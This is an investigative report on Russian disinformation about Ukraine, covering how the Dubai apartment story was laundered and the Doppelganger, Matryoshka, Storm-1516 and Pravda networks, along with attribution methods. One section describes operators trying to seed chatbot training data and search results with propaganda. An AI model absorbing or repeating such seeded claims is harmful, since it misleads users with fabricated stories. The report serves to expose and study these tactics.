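The apartment story first appeared on 2 June on two Arabic-language sites, one Tunisian and one Egyptian. Factchecker.gr's *False claim that Zelensky bought a $3.2 million apartment for his mother* (2025) found the articles by searching for the claim in Arabic. Both cited unnamed "reports" and Dubai property records, and neither named Al Arabiya. Nobody has established how the story got onto these sites, but payment is one possibility. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes leaked accounts showing that a different Russian organisation paid up to $600 for coverage in Benin and up to $2,500 in Argentina.

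The video came two days later. It opens with two seconds of real footage of an Al Arabiya presenter, then cuts to an English voice-over, photographs of Zelensky and his mother, and a sale contract. Gwara Media's *Debunking Russian fakes. No, Zelenskyy didn't buy apartments in Dubai* (2025) reports that an X account called Johnny Midnight posted it on 4 June and that it received more than 350,000 views within a day. On 5 June pro-Russian Telegram channels and Russian news sites such as Lenta.ru and Gazeta.ru spread it. The Telegram channels cited the Tunisian site, so the story seemed to their readers to come from the Arab world.

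Laundering means passing a false story through several outlets to hide its origin. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three stages. The operators put the story somewhere obscure (placement), repeat it through a mixture of outlets (layering), and wait for mainstream or foreign channels to adopt it (integration). The KGB, the Soviet security service, used the same sequence in the 1980s, but it took months or years. The apartment story went from a Tunisian website to a British politician in three days.

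The politician was Jim Ferguson, who stood unsuccessfully for Parliament for the Brexit Party in 2019. His post of 5 June had about 2 million views when RFE/RL checked it a year later, and a post by an account called Concerned Citizen had about 1.5 million. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, republished the story in English, German and Greek.

The contract was the easiest part to disprove. Its number belonged to a plot of land elsewhere in Dubai. Gwara Media also found that buyers sign this type of contract for buildings still under construction, but the Burj Khalifa was finished in 2009.

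### What the operators counted

The internal report dates from 9 June 2025, a week after the first articles. A translation published on the blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, *A Leaked Kremlin Report Reveals How They Fabricated Zelensky Dubai Apartment Story*, gives these figures:

| Source of the views | Views claimed |
|---|---|
| Foreign posts by 19 "contractors" | 10.18 million |
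| Other foreign media and accounts ("organic") | 35.97 million |
| Russian media and blogs | 39.66 million |
| Refutations | 0.41 million |
| **Total** | **86.23 million** |

RFE/RL could not verify any of this, and the operators had reason to impress whoever was paying them. Even if the total is accurate, it overstates what reached the West, because nearly half of the views were in Russian and the count includes views of articles that refuted the story. English accounted for 21.4 million views and French for 6 million, but German for only 148,300, although Germany is one of the main targets of Russian campaigns.

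The operators claimed that 78 percent of foreign views were organic, which ordinarily means that people shared something of their own accord. But that figure covers everything the 19 contractors did not post themselves, which could include posts by automated accounts and friendly networks such as Pravda. Outsiders also can't tell a paid post from a sincere one, so the real organic share could be well below 78 percent. The report doesn't name the contractors or give their fees. RFE/RL presents no evidence that Ferguson was one of them, and Ferguson did not reply to its questions.

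The story drew about 200 times as many views as its refutations did. The operators may have missed some refutations, but even if their true view count were ten times higher, the story would still have drawn about 20 times as many views.

Other stories have spread further. In late 2023 the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda and DC Weekly, a fake American news site, published a story about "Zelensky's yacht". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, reposted it on X, according to *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation for The Insider (Lyndell, 2026). JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, asked on a podcast that December whether Americans should lose their benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. His remark probably goes back to the fake story, but this is not proven, because he named no source in the passage that Lyndell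 quotes.

### The Social Design Agency

RFE/RL attributes the report on the apartment campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2002. gnidaproject, a team that tracks Russian operations, is certain that the people behind a network called Storm-1516 wrote it. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, caution that many of the leaked files have no clear author and could come from the agency, the Kremlin or somewhere else. The leaked chats place the same Kremlin official above both the agency and Storm-1516, so it matters less which of them wrote the report.

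There is good evidence that the agency works for the Russian state. In September 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit in which an FBI agent testified that the firm was under the "direction and control" of the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. The filing named Sergei Kiriyenko, the office's first deputy chief of staff, in particular. The court documents also include some of the agency's strategy papers. *States and disinformation* (Taran, 2026) quotes one whose aim was to convince Americans that their country should deal with its domestic problems instead of spending money on Ukraine.

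European journalists published a separate set of the agency's files the same month. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in which Gambashidze wears a hoodie with the words "Russian Ideological Troops" on the sleeve. VSquare, which published the investigation, reports that the planners wanted far-right parties to do well in the European Parliament elections, hoping these parties would oppose aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia. Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* reports that they planned to set Russian speakers in Latvia against Ukrainian refugees.

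These documents provide the evidence that McManus's claim about motive lacked. The agency wrote in its papers that it aimed to reduce support for Ukraine, and the FBI's testimony connects the agency to the Kremlin.

The 2026 leak shows in more detail who gives the orders. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, a Bloomberg article by Baker and Bengani (2026), reports that the leak contains 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Many are screenshots of a workplace chat, seen from the account of "Kristin Kiler". A spreadsheet in the leak assigns that alias to Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. Zakharova discusses funding and tells a colleague that they are waiting for approval from "SVK" (Kiriyenko's initials). After the 2024 leak, she demands to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings.

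European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they thought the files were genuine because of their content and style. A forger could have imitated both from the documents published in 2024, but the technical evidence would have been much harder to fake. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address that also appears in the files.

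The operators can also get into Western media without a fake. In September 2025 a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men, who had acted on instructions from Russian intelligence. The leaked report on the operation ends with a long list of articles about it from French, English and Russian outlets. Another plan, which nobody seems to have carried out, was to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle using people who believed they were working for the charity of Ukraine's first lady. The planners expected the police to catch these people.

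The files are much better evidence of the agency's aims than of its results. According to FinChannel, the 2024 records credit the agency with a meme mocking Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X, where users reshared it 86,000 times. If that is true, most of the meme's reach came from Musk's following. Lyndell, who worked from hacked correspondence between the agency and the Presidential Administration, concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

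### Doppelganger

The names researchers give to the networks that distribute this material refer to patterns of activity rather than to organisations. One firm can run several networks, and researchers sometimes disagree about which activity belongs to which network. For instance, the agency filed press coverage of the yacht story in a folder on the work of the "Doppelgänger group", although DC Weekly belonged to John Mark Dougan, whom gnidaproject identifies as a contractor for Storm-1516.

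Doppelganger copies the websites of real news organisations. Its operators register an address that differs slightly from the real one, such as washingtonpost.pm or spiegel.agency, copy the logo and layout, and publish an invented article. Fake accounts then post links to it. Software checks who is clicking and shows ordinary users the fake article, but shows platform moderators something harmless.

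The Social Design Agency runs Doppelganger with Structura, a closely related company. Doppelganger began in May 2022, and EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation, exposed it that September. It continued operating, and by August 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, had removed more than 5,000 of its accounts and pages. One batch of fake Facebook profiles all used the name Odette and claimed to work at Netflix.

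Doppelganger is also the network with the best independent measure of reach. Taran reports that Bavarian intelligence officers examined two of its servers and found 828,842 clicks from 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 104 clicks per campaign. A click is better evidence of reach than a view because somebody has to open the link, though bots and researchers click too. The network may have used other servers, so its total was probably higher, but an average of 104 is very low for a copy of *Der Spiegel* or *Le Monde*.

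Taran also cites CeMAS, a German research organisation, which recorded more than 600 original pro-Russian posts in December 2024 and January 2025, before Germany's election. Other accounts shared each post hundreds of times, but the posts received only 2.8 million views in total, or fewer than 4,700 each. Each share therefore brought in a couple of dozen views at most, fewer than a share from an account with real followers normally would.

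### Matryoshka

Matryoshka, which some researchers call Operation Overload, makes short videos with the logos of news organisations, universities or government bodies. Its operators post them on X and Telegram and send them to journalists and fact-checkers. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), explains the direct messages as an attempt to exhaust the people who verify news. Debunking a video also spreads its claim to people who would not otherwise have seen it, although the figures for the apartment story suggest that this adds little to the audience.

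Before Poland's presidential election in 2025, the network impersonated European security services in fake warnings about crimes by Ukrainians. During the Winter Olympics in February 2026, BBC Verify documented at least 35 videos that imitated media brands and official bodies. One video had more than a million views.

View counts like these are hard to trust. In October 2026 Bloomberg examined fake videos about the American midterm elections that researchers had attributed to Matryoshka, and found signs that someone had inflated the view counts. Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, explains that the aim was to make the stories look more popular than they were. False views can mislead users, who may take a clip more seriously if a million people seem to have watched it, as well as the client who pays for the campaign and the researchers who measure its reach.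 There is no reliable estimate of how many people have seen Matryoshka's videos. Some reached large audiences when well-known people shared them, and Taran names Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. among those who did.

The evidence connecting Matryoshka to the Russian state is weaker than for Doppelganger. EEAS and CCD list it as unattributed because nobody has published proof of who runs it. Attributing single clips is even harder. *Fake Euronews video claims Zelenskyy's parents under corruption investigation* (Thomas, 2026) describes a July 2026 video with Euronews branding that gathered millions of views and claimed that Ukrainian investigators had found $11 million in the bank account of Zelensky's parents. The video fits Matryoshka's methods, but that doesn't prove Matryoshka made it, because anyone can copy a logo.

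### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 invents its sources instead of copying them. A typical campaign starts with a video of a supposed witness or whistleblower, or with a forged document. An unknown website then publishes this as an investigation, and paid or friendly accounts with large followings spread it. Ukrinform's *Russian fake* describes a story of this type, though Storm-1516 may not have produced it. An outlet called the London Telegraph reported that a former anti-corruption investigator had fled Ukraine with proof that Zelensky's family owned €1.2 billion of European property. No such newspaper exists, and its website dated only from 14 August 2025.

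Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia, operated many of the network's websites from late 2023 until late 2024. He worked with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The US Treasury says a unit of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, gave the think tank and its US-based helpers money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 sites. The Washington Post identified their supervisor as Yuriy Khoroshenky, an officer in Unit 29155, which is better known for sabotage. gnidaproject has found no clear evidence that Dougan has run the websites since 2025, but it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign.

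The network now usually creates a new site for each story and abandons it afterwards, except for elections. The operators built 100 fake news sites for the 2025 German election and at least 175 for the one in Moldova.

The 2026 leak suggests that the Presidential Administration coordinates this work too. Zakharova and "Edward Bernays" exchanged reports on two campaigns that gnidaproject had already attributed to Storm-1516, one of them about Zelensky's supposed corruption. Nobody has identified "Bernays", but gnidaproject thinks a connection to the GRU is highly likely because the user also discussed sabotage in France and Germany.

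Storm-1516 seems to get more attention per story than Doppelganger. A video from a fictitious "Freedom Podcast", which accused Ukraine of reselling donated weapons to Colombian drug cartels, had more than 2 million views, and the apartment story had many more. But these are raw view counts from platforms or the operators themselves, while the Doppelganger figure counts clicks, so the difference in real readers is unknown. Storm-1516 probably gets more attention because accounts with an existing audience, such as Ferguson's, spread its stories more effectively than hundreds of bots with no followers could.

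### The Pravda network and AI training data

The Pravda network, which the French agency VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat, has hundreds of websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. A branch aimed at Ukraine has 68 websites with names such as ZOV Kharkiv and ZOV Odesa. Open-source researchers have linked that branch to a man called Yevhenii Shevchenko, but no government has formally attributed the network to the Russian state, according to EEAS and CCD.

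Taran puts the network's 2024 output at about 3.5 million articles, or more than 9,000 a day. Taran calls them AI-generated, while EEAS and CCD describe the network as an aggregator. "Aggregator" better fits the apartment story, which the network repeated but did not invent. Neither source gives readership figures.

A site with few readers can still influence people if chatbots use it. One way this could happen is through training. Companies train language models to predict enormous amounts of text collected from the web. If hundreds of sites repeat a claim in many languages, the claim appears more often in that text, and a model may learn to repeat it. Developers remove duplicates and known propaganda sites before training, which should exclude much of the material, but their filters can miss new addresses and translations.

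The other way is through web search. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and summarise what they find. The search will return plenty of reliable pages on a well-covered subject, but if someone asks about an invented Ukrainian scandal that no serious newspaper has written about, the network's copies may be nearly all it returns. An operator can exploit this within hours of publishing, whereas contaminated training data has no effect until a company trains a new model.

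Taran writes that the network aims to "poison" the data. EEAS and CCD are more careful, saying researchers still need to assess how such mass production affects language models. A high volume of online propaganda doesn't by itself show that chatbots repeat it.

The leaked files contain direct evidence that Russian operators want this to happen. A document called "Projects 2026" lists eight projects, and Laine and colleagues describe several of them:

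- A "self-filling knowledge base" for Germany that uses AI and already held more than 200,000 pages.
- "AI News", which was to produce hundreds of videos for French audiences across six social networks.
- A system to monitor nearly 10,000 accounts of opinion leaders.
- A website for influencing Western think tanks, which went online in English as the World Center for Strategic Studies and carries analyses without named authors.

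Baker and Bengani report that the German project's targets were for editors to rework 100 articles a month for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. It is unclear what "train" means here, because an outside firm cannot train another company's model. The planners may have meant publishing pages where the models' developers would collect them, or giving articles to chatbots in conversation. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that the agency tries to overwhelm search engines with pages that refer to one another, which is an indirect way to get its content into chatbots.

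A related plan for Armenia proposed a clone of Wikipedia that would have kept most of the real articles but changed the most popular ones, adding invented crimes to a leading politician's page. The agency expected the site to have 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended. The prime minister, whom the agency opposed, decisively won the June 2026 election.

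So part of the programme existed, but a plan is poor evidence of a working system. For example, *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports on a separate project in which contractors for the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, drew up detailed plans for an AI assistant that would monitor media and search closed databases, but never delivered it.

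### What do 1.39 billion views mean?

The largest figure in the recent literature comes from the joint study by EEAS and CCD. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Ukrainian center found 244,000 publications about Ukraine's bid to join the European Union, with 1.39 billion views. It also found 2,660 sources that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour: synchronised posting, coordinated reactions to news and artificial amplification, on platforms including Telegram, X, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

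The figure of 1.39 billion views comes from the part of the study about audiences in Ukraine, so it is not a count of Western views of Russian disinformation. The study also does not make clear whether all 244,000 publications were manipulative or whether they were everything the center's detection tool found on the subject, including those from the 2,660 suspicious sources. It doesn't state how many of the views those sources received.

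The report also does not define a view. Platforms count views differently, and some record one even when a user only scrolls past a post. The average is about 5,700 views per publication, but a few very popular posts could account for most of the total.

A later page gives 2,680 suspicious sources for a period that ends a month earlier, which is more than the count for the longer period. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the two counts came from different versions of the data. According to the method note, the data are a selective sample and do not represent Russian activity as a whole.

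For European audiences, the EU's diplomats instead investigated about 80 incidents individually. They give no figure for total reach, but their part of the study is more useful for understanding how material spreads. In one common sequence, Russia's foreign intelligence service issues a press release that cites anonymous sources and accuses Ukrainian leaders of corruption. State media such as TASS and Sputnik repeat it, and outlets that are less obviously Russian translate it for each country. The apartment story spread in the opposite direction, from obscure foreign sites to the Russian press.

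### How do researchers establish who is responsible?

Smith and colleagues wrote their paper on attribution for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre. They sort the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes website registrations, server addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for example whether twenty accounts post the same words within a minute. Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and who stands to gain from it.

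After the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, new websites appeared with the same content. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, counted a site as part of the network only if it matched on at least two technical details. Some sites used RT's own name servers, the computers that direct visitors to a web address, and some shared a traffic-measurement account with known RT sites. An unconnected imitator would have had little reason or opportunity to do both. More than 85 percent of visits to the sites came from EU countries.

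The other example is fondfbr.ru, the site of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Smith and colleagues note that the site has a private registrant, shares a server with about 1,700 others and uses free security certificates. They accept that none of these features proves anything alone, but argue that together they increase confidence. The increase is only slight, because millions of innocent websites have the same features. The case depends almost entirely on the foundation's publicly known connection to Prigozhin.

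Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to collect, but it is also the most easily misread, because people with no connection to Moscow often make the same arguments. Payment records would often show whether there is a connection, but investigators rarely get them without a court order or a leak. Platforms also restricted researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025, which made behavioural evidence scarcer.

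Analysts should state how confident they are in each conclusion. On Smith and colleagues' scale, 40 to 59 out of 100 is moderate confidence, 60 to 79 is high and 80 or above is very high. They recommend giving a range, since an analyst may be sure about a network's main site but unsure about the anonymous accounts that promote it. They also ask whether publishing the attribution is lawful and proportionate, because it could expose a secret source or accuse a private citizen who was exercising free speech.

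Calling an operation "Russian" doesn't specify what the Russian state did. Smith and colleagues use a scale by Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, that runs from operations a government ignores, through those it encourages, shapes or coordinates, to those it orders or carries out with its own staff. TASS and the foreign intelligence service belong at the top because the state runs them openly. Doppelganger ranks just below them because, according to the FBI's testimony and the chats, the Kremlin orders the work from a private contractor. Evidence of GRU money and Kremlin oversight supports rating Storm-1516 as at least "coordinated". Matryoshka and Pravda promote Russian interests, according to the published evidence, but nobody has shown who pays for them.

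EEAS and CCD use a similar four-layer scheme, from official channels to "state-aligned" ones, but they apply it loosely. They place Storm-1516 in the unattributed layer but link it to a GRU unit in the same passage. They do the same with Undercut, a smaller network that makes videos with AI voice-overs, attributing it to the Social Design Agency. They admit that the line between linked and aligned actors is not absolute.

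Sympathisers are the hardest group to classify, since they may believe what they say and not know who is helping them say it. In the leaked chats, Zakharova reported that statements by Dominique Delawarde, a retired French general, were "ready". She summarised their message as being that Russia was winning and peace would come on Moscow's terms. TASS published an interview with Delawarde with a similar message in April 2025. Zakharova also described arrangements to place experts in Israeli media through Paul Vallely, a retired American general. Vallely told reporters that he had no formal relationship with any Russian entity and did not recall the Israeli radio interview that TASS later quoted. The files do not show whether he knew who was behind the approach.

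## Which false stories about Ukraine do they tell?

Most of the false claims that Ward takes from McManus's report present Ukraine as a "Nazi state", Zelensky as corrupt, extravagant or a drug user, or Ukrainian refugees as criminals or a burden. Each type gives German or British taxpayers a different reason to oppose aid: Ukraine doesn't deserve it, its leaders will steal it, or Ukrainians already get too much. Most of the stories also contain something true.

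### The "Nazi state"

Babel's *Study*, a Ukrainian news report on research into Russian media, dates the accusation of Nazism to 2014. Before then, Russian media used the word "Nazism" in historical contexts. After the Revolution of Dignity, the protests that drove out a pro-Russian president, they began to claim that "neo-Nazis" had seized power in Kyiv. The American research organisation RAND notes that on the day of the 2022 invasion, Putin gave the need to "denazify" the country as a justification.

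The accusation that Nazis govern Ukraine draws on real history. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) fought Soviet rule in the 1940s and took part in massacres of Poles in Volhynia, now in western Ukraine. PISM's *Escalating the Polish-Ukrainian dispute* (2026), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, says the UPA's militias collaborated with the Nazis. The Azov Regiment, a present-day Ukrainian unit, had far-right founders. None of this shows that Nazis govern Ukraine. A joint list of far-right parties won about 2 percent of the vote in the 2019 parliamentary election, and Zelensky is Jewish.

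VoxUkraine's *Disinformation about Ukraine in Europe 2024-2025*, a survey by a Ukrainian fact-checking group, argues that this story is mainly for Western audiences, since most Ukrainians don't believe it, and is meant to reduce aid. VoxUkraine infers this from the content, but in one case the organisers put their aims in writing.

A group of Bulgarian spies produced stickers and graffiti with Azov symbols and slogans such as "No Russians/Dogs", meant to look like the work of Ukrainian radicals. Orlin Roussev led the group under the direction of Jan Marsalek, a former executive of the collapsed payments company Wirecard who had fled to Russia. Detector Media's *Hybrid aggression in the centre of Vienna* summarises an investigation by Austrian and German journalists who obtained their chats. On 24 March 2022 Marsalek wrote that he was thinking about how to "add fuel to the fire" with stickers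 around Europe. He wanted several designs because identical stickers might seem suspicious. The group also built websites that posed as Azov's European branches. It closed them in August 2022 after the FSB complained that they displayed Azov's real bank details, presumably because sympathisers could have used the details to send the regiment money.

DW's *How a Bulgarian cleaning lady became a Russian spy* (2025) reports that Tsvetanka D., a Bulgarian former cleaner, put up stickers in Vienna. Police arrested Roussev's group in London in February 2023, but the Austrian authorities disclosed the sticker campaign only in March 2025, after finding chat messages on Tsvetanka D.'s devices. The Record's *Austria uncovers alleged Russian disinformation campaign spreading lies about Ukraine* reports that, according to the interior ministry, she admitted working for Moscow. DW reports that she also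 claimed she thought she was working for Interpol.

Nobody has published a figure for how many people saw the stickers. Roussev estimated that photographs of them produced 60 percent of the publicity, but he may have exaggerated to please his client. Two days after Marsalek's message, graffiti with Azov's symbol appeared behind the Soviet war memorial in Vienna, and Russian officials and media reported it widely. A commentary in Kyiv Post suggests that Russian agents may have painted it, but this is unproven.

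The stickers really were on the walls, so a fact-checker examining the photographs would have found nothing wrong with them. Only the chats revealed, three years later, who was responsible. A more recent fake was much easier to refute. On 4 July 2026 a Russian Telegram channel posted a video about a supposed Polish intelligence report that likened Ukraine to Nazi Germany. The Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake found no such report on the agency's website. The English subtitles also attributed it to Polish military intelligence, which is a different service. A voice detector rated the narration a probable deepfake, though StopFake warns that one detector's result is weak evidence by itself.

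### Zelensky's purchases

VoxUkraine puts "total corruption" first on its list of Russian narratives for 2024. The implied argument is that there is no point in sending aid if officials steal it. Stories about luxury purchases make this accusation concrete by adding a name, a place and a price. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska's $1.1m Cartier haul* reports that false claims about Ukrainian corruption began as soon as Western governments started sending weapons and money in 2022. Many are about Zelensky and his wife, Olena Zelenska.

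In November 2024, Russian and English-speaking pro-Russian users spread a false story that Zelensky had bought a hotel in Courchevel, a French ski resort. As proof, they shared a screenshot of the hotel's supposed website, which listed a company supposedly owned by Zelenska. VoxUkraine explains that the website was forged. The hotel's real site did not mention Zelensky, and the owners were French. VoxUkraine attributes the story to Doppelganger because it used a copied website, but an invented purchase backed by a forged document is at least as typical of Storm-1516.

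The Courchevel story and the Burj Khalifa story from the following June each relied on an official-looking document that few readers would check. No reliable figure exists for how many people saw the hotel story.

Some of the invented purchases also support the Nazi accusation. According to The Economist, the Kremlin spread a story in 2023 that the couple had bought a German villa once owned by Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda chief. In another story, Zelensky bought the Kehlsteinhaus, a mountain lodge built for the Nazi party. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo landscape in Austria* (2025) records that some German-language tabloids covered it prominently.

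The drug stories are older than the hotel story but have less basis in fact, since VoxUkraine mentions no real incident behind them. In 2023 Russian operators set up at least five websites with French-sounding names, which published claims that Zelensky was a drug addict and even short cartoons about it. These stories attack his fitness to lead rather than his honesty, so they could discourage aid even among people who don't think he steals it.

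The corruption stories, by contrast, have plenty of real material to draw on. In November 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau accused a former business partner of Zelensky of organising kickbacks at the state nuclear company, Energoatom. Ukrainian journalists at Slidstvo.Info found that orphans evacuated to hotels in Turkey had suffered psychological abuse, that hotel employees had made two underage girls pregnant, and that Ukrainian officials had failed to supervise the hotels properly. Fake stories then blamed Zelenska, although Detector Media says the investigation doesn't implicate her. A reader who looked up the scandal would find that it was real, and might well assume that the claim about Zelenska was true too.

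### Refugees as criminals and a burden

False stories about refugees began within days of the first arrivals. *Disinformation on refugees from Ukraine* (Neidhardt, 2022) describes Polish posts that accused Ukrainians of committing violent crimes, taking local students' school places and pushing Polish children out of cancer hospitals. In Romania and Czechia, posts claimed that rich Ukrainians received generous support while poor locals got nothing.

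Poland does host a large number of Ukrainians, roughly 1.5 to 2 million, and they need schools, doctors and in some cases benefits. Some Ukrainians also commit crimes, and Russia has paid for a few of those crimes. PISM reports that Ukrainian citizens carried out arson and reconnaissance in Poland for Russian intelligence. Russia can therefore be partly responsible for an accurate headline about a Ukrainian arsonist, whether or not the arsonist's handlers wanted the publicity.

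One Polish case is a video that circulated on X in spring 2024. It purported to show an underground workshop making fake Ukrainian passports, followed by the forgers' arrest and trial. Ukrinform's *Fake video about fake Ukrainian passports being shared in Polish segment* (2024) traced the footage. The shot of the passport machine came from a five-year-old video about a printing house in Poland. Other shots came from Ukrainian television reports about identity documents, and the courtroom footage had nothing to do with passports or Ukraine. The fake was simple, and finding the originals was enough to refute it. The number of people who saw it is unknown.

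Other stories present Ukrainians as a burden on public services. One concerned a hospital in Poland that treats Ukrainian soldiers. In Ukrinform's *Poland debunks fake news about medical care for Ukrainian soldiers*, the Polish side replies that the soldiers are treated on a commercial basis and have no priority over Polish patients. The hospital also treats Slovak, Norwegian and French soldiers who train in the region.

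These stories affect military aid less directly than the other two families. A Pole who resents refugees could still want Ukraine to win, if only so that the refugees can go home. To affect aid, the stories would have to turn resentment of Ukrainians in Poland into opposition to helping Ukraine. PISM found that hostile Polish posts in 2026 often attacked both migration and military aid, so some people evidently connect the two.

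This family of stories is also the hardest to attribute to Russia. Neidhardt found that some came from Russian sources, but that European outlets and right-wing extremists produced and spread a significant amount. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo landscape in Poland* (2025) adds that accounts that had spread false claims about COVID-19 were prominent in spreading them about Ukraine. Many of the people behind those accounts may simply have changed subject.

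### Different stories for different countries

The commentary in Kyiv Post argues that open praise of Russia would probably backfire in **Poland**, so operators attack Ukraine and the European Union instead. They claim that Ukraine is trying to drag Poland into its war with Russia. They also exploit disputes over the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA). On 26 May 2026 Zelensky named a military unit after the "Heroes of the UPA", and on 19 June Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, announced that he was stripping him of the country's highest honour. Three days later Matryoshka accounts posted fake videos about Ukrainian "Nazism", including one in which the director of the Auschwitz museum supposedly wanted to bar Zelensky from Holocaust commemorations. Kyiv Independent's *Fact check* gives an average of about 30,000 views per post, but warns that the network often inflates its numbers.

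PISM counted 364,000 Polish-language posts with extremely hateful terms for Ukrainians between 26 May and 13 July, up 171 percent. Reactions, comments and shares rose by 345 percent to 1.2 million. The count includes posts from any source, not just Russian ones, and PISM says Russia did not engineer the crisis. The posts were more about migration, Ukrainian businesses and military aid than about the 1940s.

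In **Germany**, the stories are mostly about money, energy and the Nazi past. Marsalek wanted to stir up anti-Ukrainian feeling there in particular, to keep the country dependent on Russian gas. StopFake describes messages telling German and French voters that their governments are wasting money on Ukraine. One story about refugees claimed that Germany was deporting more than a million Ukrainians. VoxUkraine interprets this as an attempt to undermine trust in the German authorities.

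Stories aimed at the **United States** more often involve American taxes, American soldiers and Donald Trump. One claimed that California wildfires had destroyed eight homes owned by Ukraine's military leaders. Another blamed Ukraine for an attempt to kill Trump. A 19-second clip seemed to show Zelensky demanding that Americans send their "sons and daughters" to fight in Ukraine. DW found the full speech, from February 2023, in which he warned that the United States would have to fight if Ukraine lost and Russia then invaded NATO's Baltic members. ADASTRA's *Current Russian Disinformation Campaigns against Ukraine Worldwide* (2025) identifies American conservatives as a key audience and describes a shift towards personalised messages for people around Trump, such as his envoy Steve Witkoff. These messages could work without changing public opinion.

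The evidence of tailoring is weakest for the **United Kingdom**. Britain often appears in the stories as Ukraine's accomplice. Boris Johnson supposedly sabotaged a peace deal in 2022, and British intelligence supposedly helped Ukraine attack a Moscow concert hall. Veridica's *WAR PROPAGANDA* describes pro-Kremlin reports that quoted Aiden Minnis, a Briton fighting for Russia, comparing Zelensky to Hitler. Such stories could be aimed at Russians as easily as at Britons. The fake London Telegraph and Ferguson's post about the Dubai apartment are better examples of material that British readers might have seen, but neither addressed a specifically British concern.

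A Ukrainian in Britain has also committed a real crime of the kind made up in the refugee stories. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, 22, set fire to two properties linked to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. *Russia intensifies shadow war to undermine support for Ukraine* (Hryniv, 2026) reports that a Russian handler had recruited and paid Lavrynovych through Telegram without ever meeting him.

### Why the stories contradict one another

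Russian propaganda calls Zelensky a Nazi, while parts of the Western far right attack him as the Jewish head of a conspiracy. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism, found that some neo-Nazis had combined the two ideas into a new antisemitic theory. Other stories claim that Ukraine has already lost and that it is dangerous enough to start a wider war. Maldita.es' *“Western countries attack Russia” while “withdrawing aid to Ukraine”*, a study led by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, collected claims that the West was attacking Russia directly and others that it had abandoned Ukraine.

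The stories can't all be true, but most lead to the conclusion that the West should stop helping Ukraine, and a reader only has to believe one to reach it. Someone afraid of escalation may respond to a report that France has sent troops, while someone who thinks the war is hopeless may respond to a report that the allies are giving up. The French story began with a real remark by Emmanuel Macron, who said in February 2024 that he did not rule out sending Western soldiers. By March a false story was circulating that France was sending troops to the front. The French foreign ministry denied it on 6 May.

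Maldita.es cites the OECD's view that the inconsistency is deliberate and keeps Russia's opponents "off balance". Several contractors make these stories, and the leaked specification for the campaign in Norway left them free to choose the lie. A simpler explanation is that they contradict one another without any plan, because they work separately and each looks for something that will spread.

*Take away Western weapons and keep the Banderites out of the EU* (Pivtorak, Zadyraka and colleagues, 2026) studied 384 posts about Poland and Ukraine, published on Russian and pro-Russian Telegram channels between 1 and 6 July 2026. ("Banderites", after the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, is a hostile name for Ukrainian nationalists.) On 5 July the FSB quoted a Soviet report as saying that Ukrainian nationalists had killed up to 2,000 Poles in one town, but it did not publish the report itself.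 Ukrainian nationalists did massacre Poles in Volhynia, but the Ukrainian historian Volodymyr Viatrovych said that no Polish, Ukrainian or German source confirmed this story.

Other posts seemed designed to anger Ukrainians. Zbigniew Bogucki, who heads the Polish president's office, had condemned the killings in "Volhynia and Eastern Lesser Poland", using an old Polish name for part of what is now western Ukraine. Telegram channels circulated the clip with a Ukrainian voice-over that left out the killings and made the remark sound like a claim to Ukrainian territory. Several channels reposted one version within one to three seconds of each other. Pivtorak and colleagues take this as proof of a central source. Channels that automatically copy one another could also produce this pattern, but in either case the posts were not independent reactions.

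This argument helps Russia even if neither side wins it, because most Western weapons for Ukraine cross Poland and Ukraine needs Polish consent to join the European Union.

### Disinformation or dissent?

Bogucki also said that glorifying Bandera would not help Ukraine integrate into the Western world. The Ukrainian organisation Myrotvorets added him to its database for these remarks, accusing him of manipulating information to incite hatred. Bogucki replied that he was an enemy of "Banderism", not of Ukraine. His statement was a political judgement about a real event, the Ukrainian parliament's vote on 1 July to establish a National Pantheon. The Telegram version was disinformation because it changed what he said.

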